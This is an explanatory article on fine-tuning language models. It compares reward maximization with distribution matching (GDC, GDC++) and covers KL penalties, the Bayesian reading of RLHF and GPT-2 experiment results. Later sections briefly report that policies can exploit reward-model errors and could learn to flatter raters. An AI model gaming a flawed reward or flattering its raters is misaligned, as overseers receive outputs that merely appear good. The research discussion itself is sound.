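# Distribution matching (GDC++) and catastrophic forgetting in language model fine-tuning

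## Two ways to fine-tune a language model

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, picking each piece according to probabilities it has learned from a large body of existing writing. Developers call this learning stage pretraining and usually follow it with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that changes what the model tends to write, for instance to make its answers less toxic or to keep it to one topic. During fine-tuning, a model may pick up the new behaviour but lose much of what it learned in pretraining, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

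Developers can fine-tune a language model in two ways. In reward maximization, they score each text the model produces and train the model to raise its average score. In distribution matching, they first specify how often the finished model should produce each text, then train the model to approximate those frequencies.

Tomasz Korbak, Hady Elsahar, Germán Kruszewski and Marc Dymetman studied how the two approaches relate in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022). They did much of the work at Naver Labs Europe, a laboratory in France that had published a distribution-matching method the year before. Users of reward maximization already commonly countered forgetting with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The researchers asked whether adding this penalty amounts to distribution matching, and whether techniques from reinforcement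 learning could make distribution matching train better.

### Reward maximization and the KL penalty

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. The pretrained model, or base model, therefore defines a probability distribution a(x) over all possible texts x. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters of a copy of the base model. This copy is called the policy and written π(x).

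The simplest algorithm for reward maximization is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced long before language models of this kind existed. Given a reward R(x) for each text, the objective is the average reward over the policy's own outputs:

J = E_{x∼π}[R(x)] = Σ π(x) R(x)

To climb this objective one needs its gradient, the direction in parameter space in which J rises fastest. Since ∇π(x) = π(x) ∇log π(x), the gradient is again an average over the policy's outputs:

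∇J = E_{x∼π}[R(x) ∇log π(x)]

The algorithm samples a text, scores it, and shifts the parameters to make that text more likely, by an amount proportional to the score. Each step is noisy, but Williams proved that the average step follows the gradient.

The base model is only the starting point for training and doesn't appear in these formulas, so the best possible policy depends only on the reward. If one text has the highest reward, that policy produces it every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from two more familiar problems, poor exploration and a flawed reward. Better exploration would not prevent collapse, because a policy that had seen every possible text would still produce only the one with the highest reward. A better reward would not prevent it either, and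 even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a model that can write only one thing.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a GPT-2 model to continue passages from books, with a classifier of positive and negative product reviews as the reward. Without any penalty, the model continued three quite different passages with the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated this output 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for entropy (randomness in the output) made the strings more varied, but they were still gibberish, so the training evidently also had to keep outputs near ordinary language.

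Their remedy was to subtract a KL penalty from the reward. For a text x the modified reward is

r(x) − β log(π(x)/a(x))

where r is the original reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. A text that the policy has made much likelier than it was under the base model loses reward; a text that has become rarer gains some. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the penalty equals β times KL(π, a), the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the base model.

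Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy among texts where the reward is still valid. In their style tasks, the human raters judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. It was hard to choose β in advance because runs with the same β could end at quite different distances from the base model. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near a set value, such as 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment. (A nat is the unit of divergence under natural logarithms.) The penalty also gives the objective an implicit target distribution.

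### Two directions of divergence, two meanings of forgetting

For two distributions p and q, the divergence is

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Their order matters because the first distribution determines how much each text counts in the average.

The forward KL, KL(p, π), averages over texts from the target p. It is large when the policy π gives very little probability to something the target contains. The reverse KL, KL(π, p), averages over texts from the policy and is large when the policy produces texts that the target makes very unlikely. A policy that puts all its probability on a small part of the target can have a modest reverse KL and a very large forward KL.

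The literature uses "forgetting" to mean either a change in the distribution of texts a model produces or a loss of abilities. Korbak and colleagues use the first meaning in their comparison of the two approaches. They measure drift as the divergence KL(π, a), and lost diversity with Distinct-n, which detects repetition within a text, and Self-BLEU-n, which detects overlap between texts. They do not test whether the fine-tuned model can still answer questions or write code.

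Forgetting can also mean a loss of ability. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on a new task, such as mathematics or using software tools, then checked whether scores fell on unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU (general knowledge) and HumanEval (programming). A model that has learned to write only about sports has drifted, and so has forgotten in the first sense, but it may not have become worse at programming. Shenfeld and colleagues found that divergence from the base model predicts the drop in scores well. The link looks weaker in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), where the correlation between the two across models, methods and datasets was only 0.52. Low drift is therefore some evidence that a model has kept its abilities, but not enough to replace testing them.

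### The target distribution in GDC

The method from Naver Labs Europe is called Generation with Distributional Control, or GDC. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman published it in 2021 in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. The user specifies a constraint that the model's outputs should meet. Many distributions will meet it, and GDC targets the distribution p that is closest to the base model a, as measured by KL(p, a).

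With a yes/no constraint the answer is very simple. Let b(x) be 1 if text x satisfies the constraint and 0 if it does not. The closest distribution among those that always satisfy it is

p(x) = a(x) b(x) / Z

where Z is the sum of a(x)b(x) over all texts, or in other words the share of the base model's outputs that already satisfy the constraint. One could sample from p, slowly, by letting the base model write and throwing away every text that fails.

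In a simple example, there are four possible texts, A, B, C and D. Only C and D satisfy the constraint, so they get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

| | Base model | Satisfies the constraint | GDC target | Everything on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.50 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Text B | 0.30 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Text C | 0.15 | yes | 0.75 | 0 |
| Text D | 0.05 | yes | 0.25 | 1 |
| Average reward | 0.20 | | 1 | 1 |
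| KL from the base model | 0 | | ln 5 ≈ 1.61 | ln 20 ≈ 3.00 |

Here Z = 0.2, so the target multiplies the probabilities of C and D by five and sets those of A and B to zero. C remains three times as likely as D. Every allowed text has p(x)/a(x) = 1/Z, so the divergence of p from a is exactly ln(1/Z), or ln 5. Any other distribution c that satisfies the constraint has a larger divergence from a, by KL(c, p). For example, putting all the probability on D gives a divergence of ln 5 + ln 4 = ln 20.

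The same formula gives the minimum drift that a constraint requires. Korbak and colleagues constrained one model to use the word "amazing" in every text, and estimated that about one in 10,000 of the base model's texts contained it. Any model that fully satisfies this constraint must drift by at least ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, so only drift beyond that amount is avoidable.

The two directions of KL also give different results in this example. If the policy puts all its probability on D, its reverse KL from the target is only ln 4 ≈ 1.39, because the target allows D. Its forward KL is infinite, because the target also allows C, which the policy never produces. For an untrained copy of the base model, the forward KL is ln 5 and the reverse KL is infinite, because the base model can produce A and B, which the target excludes.

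Reward maximization does not distinguish between the last two columns of the table, because both earn an average reward of 1, as does every other split between C and D. The objective therefore allows collapse here but does not require it. Once the policy produces only C and D, the average REINFORCE step is zero, but sampling noise can still move the policy from one split to another, and no term in the objective counteracts that drift. Khalifa and colleagues also note that REINFORCE can end up at any distribution that satisfies the constraint, and that a single text is the optimum only when the rewards have no ties.

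One of their experiments happens to test this. They asked for very positive texts, using a classifier as the constraint. With the plain yes/no reward, which many texts share, REINFORCE produced texts full of repeated words, though each of the printed examples occurred only once in 10,000 samples. They then ran REINFORCE with a(x)b(x) as the reward, which typically has a single highest value (in the four-text world it belongs to C). All 10,000 samples were the same sentence, a thank-you to supporters of local journalism. The KL penalty didn't guarantee variety either, since two sentences made up almost 80% of the sample under the method of Ziegler and colleagues.

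### Targets for proportions

Some goals concern the whole collection of outputs, so no single output can meet or fail them. Elsahar, Dymetman and Khalifa (2021), in a plain-language account of GDC, give the example of a model that writes biographies. Only about 7% of its biographies are about women, and the goal is 50%.

A fixed reward for single texts cannot express such a goal. Say that a biography of a woman earns r₁ and any other earns r₀, and let m be the share about women. The average reward is m·r₁ + (1 − m)·r₀, which is a straight line in m. If r₁ is larger, the best share is 100%; if r₀ is larger, it is zero; if they are equal, every share is as good as every other. There is no choice of rewards for which one half is the single best answer. One could raise the reward for women's biographies whenever they are scarce, but then the reward depends on the model's other outputs and is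 no longer fixed. (The argument is about reward alone. A KL penalty adds a curved term to the straight line, and the best share can then fall in between.)

GDC describes the goal with features φᵢ(x), here a single one that is 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise, and a desired average for each. The closest distribution to the base model that has those averages takes the form

p(x) ∝ a(x) exp(Σ λᵢφᵢ(x))

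Each λᵢ makes texts with feature i more common if it is positive and rarer if it is negative. We can calculate λ for the biographies by hand. Khalifa and colleagues measured a starting share of 7.4% for women, so women's biographies need a weight of 0.926/0.074 ≈ 12.5 relative to the rest to make up half the total, which gives λ ≈ 2.53. The resulting divergence from the base model is about 0.65 nats. Requiring every biography to be about a woman would raise it to 2.6 nats.

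With several overlapping features there is no such shortcut, and GDC fits the λᵢ numerically:

1. Draw a large batch of texts from the base model.
2. Give each text the weight exp(Σ λᵢφᵢ(x)), leaving the λᵢ as unknowns.
3. Compute the weighted average of each feature over the batch. This estimates the average that the feature would have under p.
4. Adjust the λᵢ by gradient descent until the estimates are close to the desired averages.

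When the λᵢ change, the procedure reuses the same samples and recomputes only their weights. It also covers mixed goals, such as biographies that are all about scientists, half of them women. For a requirement that every text must meet, λ tends towards infinity, but a large finite value is close enough in practice.

The formula for the target distribution p gives the relative weight of any finished text, but a language model has to generate text one token at a time. GDC therefore trains a policy to approximate p, using an algorithm called Distributional Policy Gradient, which reduces the forward KL. The policy can still fall well short of the target. In the biography experiment, where the target was 50% women, the share rose from 7.4% to about 36%.

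The training algorithm may not be the only problem. Khalifa and colleagues also sampled a million texts from GPT-2, kept the roughly 4,600 that contained "amazing", and fine-tuned the model on most of them with ordinary supervised training. Those texts are in effect samples from the exact target distribution. Yet when the model's loss on held-out texts was lowest, only about 56% of its outputs contained the word, and further training raised that share only as the model began to memorize its examples. The researchers acknowledge that a much larger training set might have worked better, but they suspect that GPT-2 has trouble learning a rule of the form "this word must appear somewhere".

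## The KL penalty as a hidden target, and RLHF as Bayesian inference

GDC starts from an explicit target distribution. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a target too, although its users choose only a reward r and a penalty weight β. Korbak and colleagues identify that target in the first theorem of their comparison:

p_β(x) = a(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is again the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies the base model's probability for each text by a factor that grows with the reward, and the differences between texts become sharper as β gets smaller. According to the theorem, a policy that maximizes the penalized reward

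J(π) = E_{x∼π}[r(x)] − β KL(π, a)

also minimizes the reverse KL to this target, KL(π, p_β).

### The proof

The proof begins with the definition of the reverse KL:

KL(π, p_β) = E_{x∼π}[log π(x) − log p_β(x)]

The formula for the target gives log p_β(x) = log a(x) + r(x)/β − log Z. Substituting this, and grouping log π with log a, gives

KL(π, p_β) = E_{x∼π}[log(π(x)/a(x))] − E_{x∼π}[r(x)]/β + log Z

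The first term is KL(π, a), so the first two terms together equal −J(π)/β:

KL(π, p_β) = log Z − J(π)/β

Z depends on the base model, the reward and β, but not on the policy, so any change to the policy that raises J also lowers the divergence. The best policy that a given network can represent is therefore the same under both objectives. If the policy could be any distribution, the best one would be p_β, where the divergence is zero.

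The penalized reward contains log π(x), so it changes with the policy's parameters, and in general the gradient needs an extra term for this. Here the extra term is −β E_{x∼π}[∇log π(x)] = −β Σ ∇π(x), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The ordinary REINFORCE update is therefore still correct.

Korbak and colleagues note that Ziegler's team had already mentioned the optimal policy without deriving it, and present the proof through the reverse KL as their own. Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) had developed the underlying idea, KL-penalized control, much earlier in optimal control theory. A related line of work, control as inference, treats decision-making as inferring what an agent probably did, given that it did well. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, trace that line through Dayan and Hinton (1997), Toussaint and Storkey (2006) and a 2018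 review by Levine.

### What β does to the target

In the four-text example, C and D have a reward of 1, and A and B have a reward of 0. At β = 0.5 the target multiplies the weights of C and D by exp(2) ≈ 7.39, which raises their combined weight from 0.20 to 1.48. A and B keep their combined weight of 0.80. C and D therefore make up 1.48/2.28 of the target, or about 65%.

| | Base model | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | GDC target (β → 0) |
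|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.50 | 0.220 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Text B | 0.30 | 0.132 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Text C | 0.15 | 0.487 | 0.7499 | 0.75 |
| Text D | 0.05 | 0.162 | 0.2500 | 0.25 |
| Constraint satisfaction | 20% | 65% | 99.98% | 100% |
| Drift from the base model | 0 | 0.47 | 1.607 | 1.609 |
| Forward KL from the GDC target | 1.61 | 0.43 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Reverse KL to the GDC target | infinite | infinite | infinite | 0 |

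C stays three times as likely as D throughout. When β is large, fully satisfying the constraint gives a low penalized reward. At β = 0.5, the hidden target has a penalized reward of 0.41, while the GDC target has 0.195, slightly less than the base model's 0.20.

The same β can mean very different things for different constraints. β = 0.1 gives almost perfect satisfaction here, but if only one text in 10,000 satisfies the constraint at the start, as with the word "amazing", the target at β = 0.1 satisfies it only about 69% of the time. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, therefore proposes choosing the desired share μ first and calculating β from it. If s is the base model's share,

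1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − s)/s)

To reach 90%, β must be about 0.23 if the base model starts at 10%, and about 0.45 if it starts at 50%. Choosing β this way requires estimating s, the base model's starting rate, for instance by checking a batch of its outputs.

GDC's exponential target has the same form, with λ in place of 1/β. If biographies of women earn a reward of 1, a penalty weight of 1/2.53 ≈ 0.40 gives the same half-and-half target as GDC. Any target P that gives every text some weight is the hidden target of the reward β log(P(x)/a(x)), so the formula allows almost any target, although Korbak and colleagues describe the hidden target as restrictive compared with GDC's free choice. In practice, a GDC user states the proportions and solves for the weights, while someone using a KL penalty picks the weights and finds out the proportions afterwards.

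### Why small β can still cause collapse

As β goes to 0, the hidden target approaches the GDC target, but the reverse KL in the last row of the table stays infinite. As with the untrained copy of the base model, this is because any chance of producing A or B, which the GDC target excludes, makes the reverse KL infinite. Standard language models give every text at least a tiny probability, so they all have an infinite reverse KL to the GDC target. The reverse KL therefore cannot rank a good model above a bad one, but the forward KL can.

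One could still hope to get close by making β very small. Dymetman, who also worked on GDC and on the 2022 comparison, argues that this can backfire. For two policies π and π′ with satisfaction rates μ and μ′, the difference in penalized reward is

J(π′) − J(π) = (μ′ − μ) − β [KL(π′, a) − KL(π, a)]

When β is small enough, even a slight advantage in satisfaction outweighs any difference in drift. Dymetman compares a policy that is 93% valid and keeps nearly the right proportions with one that is 98% valid but puts 88% of its probability on a single text. The second policy scores higher once β falls below about 0.064.

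This would do no harm if the network could represent the target exactly, since the target is fully valid and has the least drift of all fully valid distributions. But a network may be unable to represent the target, while it can easily memorize one valid text. Dymetman demonstrated the effect on sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. The policy chose each token based only on the one before it, so it couldn't compare the last token with the first. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them.

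Minimizing the forward KL kept the same small model much more varied, but only about 39% of its outputs were valid, barely more than the base model's 35%. So both directions of KL give poor results, in different ways, when the model is too weak for the target. A larger model that could represent the target also collapsed at small β when training began from the base model, so a weak model is not the only cause. Starting from a solution for a larger β greatly reduced the problem. Dymetman presents the link between small β and collapse as a qualitative prediction, without a formal guarantee. This link could plausibly explain why models trained on automatically checked answers often get better at answering on the first try but solve fewer problems than before when given many tries.

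### Prior, evidence and posterior

The best-known use of the KL penalty is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of texts, a reward model learns to predict which text they prefer, and the policy then trains on the reward model's scores with a KL penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret this last step as Bayesian inference, which means updating a prior belief based on evidence.

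Their derivation is easiest to follow with β = 1 and a reward that is the logarithm of a probability. Let exp(r(x)) be the probability that text x is inoffensive. The base model is the prior, and the evidence is that the text turned out to be inoffensive. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior

p(x | inoffensive) = a(x) exp(r(x)) / Z

This is the hidden target, and Z is the probability that a random text from the base model is inoffensive. For other values of β, r/β replaces r, so β controls the strength of the evidence. In the four-text example, the evidence favours C and D over A and B by a factor of 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

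Training is then a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a family of manageable distributions for the closest one. With β = 1, the last line of the proof becomes log Z = J(π) + KL(π, p). KL divergence is never negative, so J(π) is at most log Z. J(π) is therefore an evidence lower bound, and maximizing such a bound is the standard method of variational inference.

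Researchers define the likelihood from the reward, so the "evidence" that a text is good is not an observation, as a medical test result would be. The mathematics holds for any reward, including a bad one.

### Choosing the target and reaching it

Korbak, Perez and Buckley think the greatest benefit of the Bayesian reading is that it separates modelling, which means choosing the target distribution, from inference, which means sampling from it. A fine-tuned model may behave badly because the target was wrong or because training did not get close to it, and these problems need different fixes.

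Fine-tuning is one method of inference. Rejection sampling, which discards unwanted texts, is a slower one that also works for the softer hidden targets. To sample from the target at β = 0.5 in the four-text example, one would keep every C and D, and keep an A or B with probability exp(−2), about 13.5%. Roughly 31% of the draws survive, and 65% of the survivors satisfy the constraint, which matches the target. The number of draws needed rises quickly for rare features. Requiring "amazing" in every text would take about 10,000 draws for each success. Still, a forum version of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* suggests that a developer could use sampling to try out a target before training a model on it.

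Hwang and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents that run on proprietary models, which outsiders cannot train. Their method starts 15 attempts at a task in parallel. At chosen steps, a smaller trained model predicts how much reward each attempt will earn, and the method drops weak attempts and copies promising ones. If the predictions were perfect, the weighted collection of attempts would approach the posterior as the number of attempts grew.

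GPT-5.1 scored 0.597 with this method on SciWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, compared with 0.533 for the best of 15 independent attempts. The method did worse than independent attempts on the crafting game TextCraft, scoring 0.790 compared with 0.889, perhaps because it discarded attempts that would have succeeded. A small open model with 25 attempts per task also beat a version of itself fine-tuned with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. These scores count only the best attempt in each batch, so they show that the method is useful for search but are weak evidence of how closely it approximates the posterior.

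### The double dissociation argument

Korbak, Perez and Buckley go on to argue that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. They call the argument a double dissociation. The term comes from neuropsychology, where researchers separate two abilities by finding one patient who has lost only the first and another who has lost only the second. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

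1. Reinforcement learning without divergence minimization leads to degenerate models.
2. Divergence minimization without reinforcement learning works well, as with GDC and ordinary supervised training.
3. Therefore divergence minimization, and not reward maximization, seems to account for the success of KL-penalized reinforcement learning.

The first premise is true of the optimal policy when one text has the highest reward, and researchers have seen degeneration in tasks from translation to dialogue. But real training stops long before the optimum, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a healthy run with β = 0. The evidence for the second premise comes from different tasks than the ones that made RLHF popular. GDC had steered fairly small models towards chosen words, topics and proportions, though it sometimes fell well short of its targets. Nobody had shown by then that it could turn a model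 into an assistant that people prefer.

Even if both premises are true, they support only the narrower conclusion that the target should include the base model and that reinforcement learning is not the only way to approach that target. GDC does not use reinforcement learning's objective, but it still needs the constraint in its target to serve the same purpose as the reward. Without the reward, the best policy under a KL penalty is the base model.

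The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a rival explanation, that the penalty protects against a policy that exploits errors in the reward model. If that is why it works, other ways of limiting drift from the base model should work about as well. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues that suggest they do. At a given KL from the base model, training with an explicit KL penalty earned more reward from the imperfect reward model than stopping early did, but no more true reward. This explanation is compatible with the Bayesian one, since a strong prior is a sensible response to unreliable evidence, but the result counts against the idea that the exact form of the objective explains RLHF's success.

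Some readers also rejected the assumption that collapse is bad. One commenter on the forum version argued that a model should often give the single answer that looks best, and that anyone who wants variety should put it in the reward. The paper partly anticipates this objection for tasks such as translation, arguing that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is and that the single most likely output is often poor. These are good reasons to keep a distribution during training, but they don't settle what the finished model should do when one answer is clearly right.

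### Where theory and practice part

Korbak, Perez and Buckley call their Bayesian account preliminary and concede that it gives little guidance on choosing training hyperparameters. It also did not explain why average reward grows roughly in line with the square root of the drift KL(π, a) throughout RLHF training, as Bai and colleagues (2022) had found. The formula for the hidden target does give such a law, but only close to the base model, where the gain in reward is proportional to 1/β and the drift to 1/β². That law also describes the targets, whereas Bai and colleagues measured models during training.

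The reward model is a more serious limit. It is a proxy for what people want, and policies can learn to exploit its mistakes. The annotators who supply the comparisons also disagree with each other. In two well-known RLHF projects, pairs of annotators agreed only 68% and 72% of the time. If the reward is faulty, even the exact posterior is the wrong target. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that a KL penalty towards a purely predictive base model would not reliably control an advanced agent if its reward differs, even rarely, from what its designers want.

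The theorem matters to Hubinger and colleagues because they hope fine-tuned models will remain predictors that answer under a known condition, and under the Bayesian reading they would. They warn that the condition is often hard to identify. A reward for showing a cat corresponds to a clear condition, but a reward for images that people find beautiful could teach a model about beauty, the tastes of particular raters, or how to flatter them. They suggest asking people how probable it is that an output has a given property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward, which fits the derivation above.

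They also note that models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning often settle on one successful kind of response and stop producing others that are equally good. The true posterior would keep equally rewarded texts in the same proportions as the base model, so these models have not reached it. Hubinger and colleagues attribute this to the reverse KL, which only lightly penalises a model for leaving out part of the target.

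## GDC++: the training rule and the 2022 experiments

GDC trains its policy with Distributional Policy Gradient (DPG), which Parshakova and colleagues introduced in 2019 for targets of the form p(x) = P(x)/Z, where P(x) is a text's unnormalized weight. Korbak and colleagues observed that DPG's update has nearly the same form as REINFORCE's and the same noise problem, so they adopted a standard reinforcement learning method for reducing the noise.

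### The DPG gradient

DPG lowers the forward KL, which is Σ p(x) log p(x) − Σ p(x) log π(x). Only the second sum depends on the policy, so the direction of steepest descent is

−∇KL(p, π) = Σ p(x) ∇log π(x)

With samples from p, following this direction would be ordinary supervised training. Such samples are usually hard to get, so DPG samples from the policy and corrects for the difference by weighting each text by p(x)/π(x):

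−∇KL(p, π) = (1/Z) E_{x∼π}[(P(x)/π(x)) ∇log π(x)]

The constant 1/Z affects only the step size. The rest is the REINFORCE update with the pseudo-reward P(x)/π(x) in place of the reward. In the four-text example, when the policy is still a copy of the base model, the pseudo-rewards of A, B, C and D are 0, 0, 1 and 1, the same as their ordinary rewards.

The two differ once the policy changes. Suppose it now produces C 90% of the time and D 10%, while the target probabilities are 75% and 25%. The ordinary rewards of C and D are still 1 each, but the pseudo-rewards are 0.15/0.9 ≈ 0.17 for C and 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 for D. Each sample of D counts three times as much as a sample of C, and the average update moves probability back towards D.

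DPG does not maximize the average pseudo-reward, because that average never changes. For any policy that can produce every text in the target,

E_{x∼π}[P(x)/π(x)] = Σ P(x) = Z

The pseudo-reward depends on the policy's probabilities, so the full gradient of its average has a second term, E_{x∼π}[∇(P(x)/π(x))], which exactly cancels the first. DPG omits the second term, leaving the gradient of a different objective, the forward KL. With a KL penalty, the corresponding term is zero.

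### Subtracting Z

In the four-text example, 80% of the first samples are A or B. Their pseudo-reward is 0, so they produce no update at all. Reinforcement learning reduces this kind of noise with a baseline, usually the average reward, which the algorithm subtracts from each reward. For DPG the average is Z, and the update becomes

E_{x∼π}[(P(x)/π(x) − Z) ∇log π(x)]

Subtracting the baseline changes the average update by −Z Σ ∇π(x). This term is zero for the same reason as the extra term under a KL penalty, so the baseline adds no bias. In the example, Z is 0.2 and the weights 0, 0, 1, 1 become −0.2, −0.2, 0.8, 0.8, so sampling A or B now makes that text less likely.

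The baseline helps even more near the end of training. When the policy matches the target, P(x)/π(x) equals Z for every text the policy produces, so every update is zero. Without the baseline, each update would still push up the probability of the sampled text, and these pushes would cancel only on average.

Z is also convenient to estimate because it depends only on the target, whereas the average reward in ordinary reinforcement learning changes with the policy. The algorithm can therefore average over everything it has sampled so far. The constant that reduces noise the most gives more weight to texts with large gradients, so it can differ from Z, but the two are equal once the policy matches the target.

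### Sampling from a proposal

GDC draws its training texts from a separate model q, called the proposal, which changes only occasionally. The weight of a text is then P(x)/q(x). Subtracting Z alone would now bias the update, because ∇log π(x) does not generally average to zero over texts from q. GDC++ subtracts Zπ(x)/q(x) instead, which again changes the average by −Z Σ ∇π(x) = 0. The full weight is

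P(x)/q(x) − Zπ(x)/q(x) = Z (p(x) − π(x))/q(x)

It is positive if the target gives the text more probability than the policy does, and negative if it gives less. Training repeats four steps:

1. Sample a batch of texts from q, which starts as the base model.
2. Update the policy with the weights above.
3. Average P(x)/q(x) over the batch to improve a running estimate of Z.
4. Estimate KL(p, π) and KL(p, q), and replace q with a copy of the policy if the policy is closer to the target.

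Khalifa and colleagues introduced the replacement rule and found that it speeds up training. It matters most for rare features. If the base model produces the feature in one text out of 10,000, about 95% of its 512-text batches contain no example of it.

### Ten tasks and the effect of batch size

Korbak and colleagues tested the methods on GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), using texts of 40 tokens. Six tasks had yes/no constraints: the text had to contain "amazing", contain "WikiLeaks", contain a word from a science list, contain a word from a politics list, be classified as positive, or be classified as negative. The other four tasks involved proportions and started from a GPT-2 model with extra training on Wikipedia biographies. GDC and GDC++ ran on all ten tasks. REINFORCE and the KL-penalized method of Ziegler and colleagues ran only on the six yes/no tasks, because their fixed rewards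 cannot express proportions.

The researchers measured the variance of the gradient estimates on two tasks, with three runs each, and found that the baseline reduced it. The benefit was clearest with small batches. On the "amazing" task with 256 texts per batch, GDC++ reached 50% constraint satisfaction after 1 million samples, and GDC never reached it. With 2,048 texts per batch, GDC++ needed 4 million samples to reach 50%.

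The 2022 paper concluded that stable training with small batches makes GDC++ more sample-efficient. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), cautions that a large-batch run might do equally well if it used each sample for several updates. The figures are consistent with this, since the small-batch run made twice as many updates with a quarter of the samples. It made about 3,900 updates (1 million samples in batches of 256), compared with about 1,950 for the large-batch run (4 million samples in batches of 2,048).

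### Results on the yes/no tasks

Each cell below gives constraint satisfaction, drift in nats and Self-BLEU-5 (higher means less diverse), in that order.

| Task | Base model | REINFORCE | Ziegler's method | GDC | GDC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 78.39 / 0.96 | 0.82 / 5.88 / 0.88 | 0.65 / 5.06 / 0.87 | 0.69 / 4.74 / 0.87 |
| "WikiLeaks" | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 117.24 / 0.97 | 0.68 / 6.03 / 0.90 | 0.75 / 7.96 / 0.90 | 0.77 / 7.53 / 0.91 |
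| Science list | 0.06 / 0.00 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 66.68 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 5.88 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 2.89 / 0.87 | 0.54 / 2.11 / 0.86 |
| Politics list | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 65.06 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 5.92 / 0.92 | 0.58 / 2.49 / 0.88 | 0.49 / 1.35 / 0.87 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.17 / 0.01 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 80.07 / 0.95 | 0.98 / 5.98 / 0.91 | 0.59 / 1.89 / 0.87 | 0.60 / 1.88 / 0.87 |
| Negative sentiment | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 70.38 / 0.93 | 0.95 / 6.00 / 0.92 | 0.52 / 1.79 / 0.88 | 0.51 / 1.63 / 0.88 |

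REINFORCE satisfied every constraint but drifted by 65 to 117 nats. One of its texts for the "amazing" task contains "so amazing it is amazing so amazing haha amazing as amazing". On five of the tasks, the share of tokens that occur only once in a text fell from 0.86 to between 0.26 and 0.69. On negative sentiment it fell only to 0.83, so not every run produced texts that repeated themselves.

Korbak and colleagues report superior constraint satisfaction in their abstract. This is true relative to GDC, since GDC++ satisfied the constraints better on seven of the ten tasks, and it also drifted less on all ten. Most of the gains in satisfaction were only 0.01 to 0.04, and the paper gives no error bars, although the researchers say results varied negligibly between random seeds.

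GDC++ satisfied the constraint less often than Ziegler's method on five of the six tasks, and it also drifted less on those five. On the sixth, "WikiLeaks", it satisfied the constraint more often and drifted more. The two methods produced similarly diverse text. Their Self-BLEU-5 scores differed by at most 0.05, and repetition within texts hardly differed.

### How much drift was necessary?

Ziegler's method adjusts its penalty to keep drift near a target, which Korbak and colleagues set at 6.0 nats for every task. The drifts of 5.88 to 6.03 nats therefore mostly reflect this setting. The experiments do not show how often the method would have satisfied the constraints with a target of 2 nats.

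A fairer comparison takes into account how much drift each level of satisfaction requires. If a share s of the base model's texts satisfies the constraint, any policy with satisfaction μ must drift by at least

μ log(μ/s) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − s))

A policy reaches this minimum if it keeps the base model's proportions both among the texts that satisfy the constraint and among those that do not. The table gives the formula's results for both methods, using base rates of 0.001 for "amazing" and 0.0001 for "WikiLeaks".

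| Task | Ziegler: least drift | Ziegler: excess | GDC++: least drift | GDC++: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | 5.19 | 0.69 | 4.15 | 0.59 |
| "WikiLeaks" | 5.64 | 0.39 | 6.55 | 0.98 |
| Science list | 2.81 | 3.07 | 0.86 | 1.25 |
| Politics list | 2.66 | 3.26 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Positive sentiment | 1.64 | 4.34 | 0.46 | 1.42 |
| Negative sentiment | 1.75 | 4.25 | 0.42 | 1.21 |

On positive sentiment, raising satisfaction from 0.17 to 0.60 requires a drift of at least about 0.46 nats, and GDC++ drifted by 1.88. Raising it to 0.98 requires at least about 1.64 nats, and Ziegler's method drifted by 5.98. Ziegler's method exceeded its minimum by more nats, but GDC++ was also inefficient, since it drifted further to reach 0.60 than the 1.77 nats required for full satisfaction.

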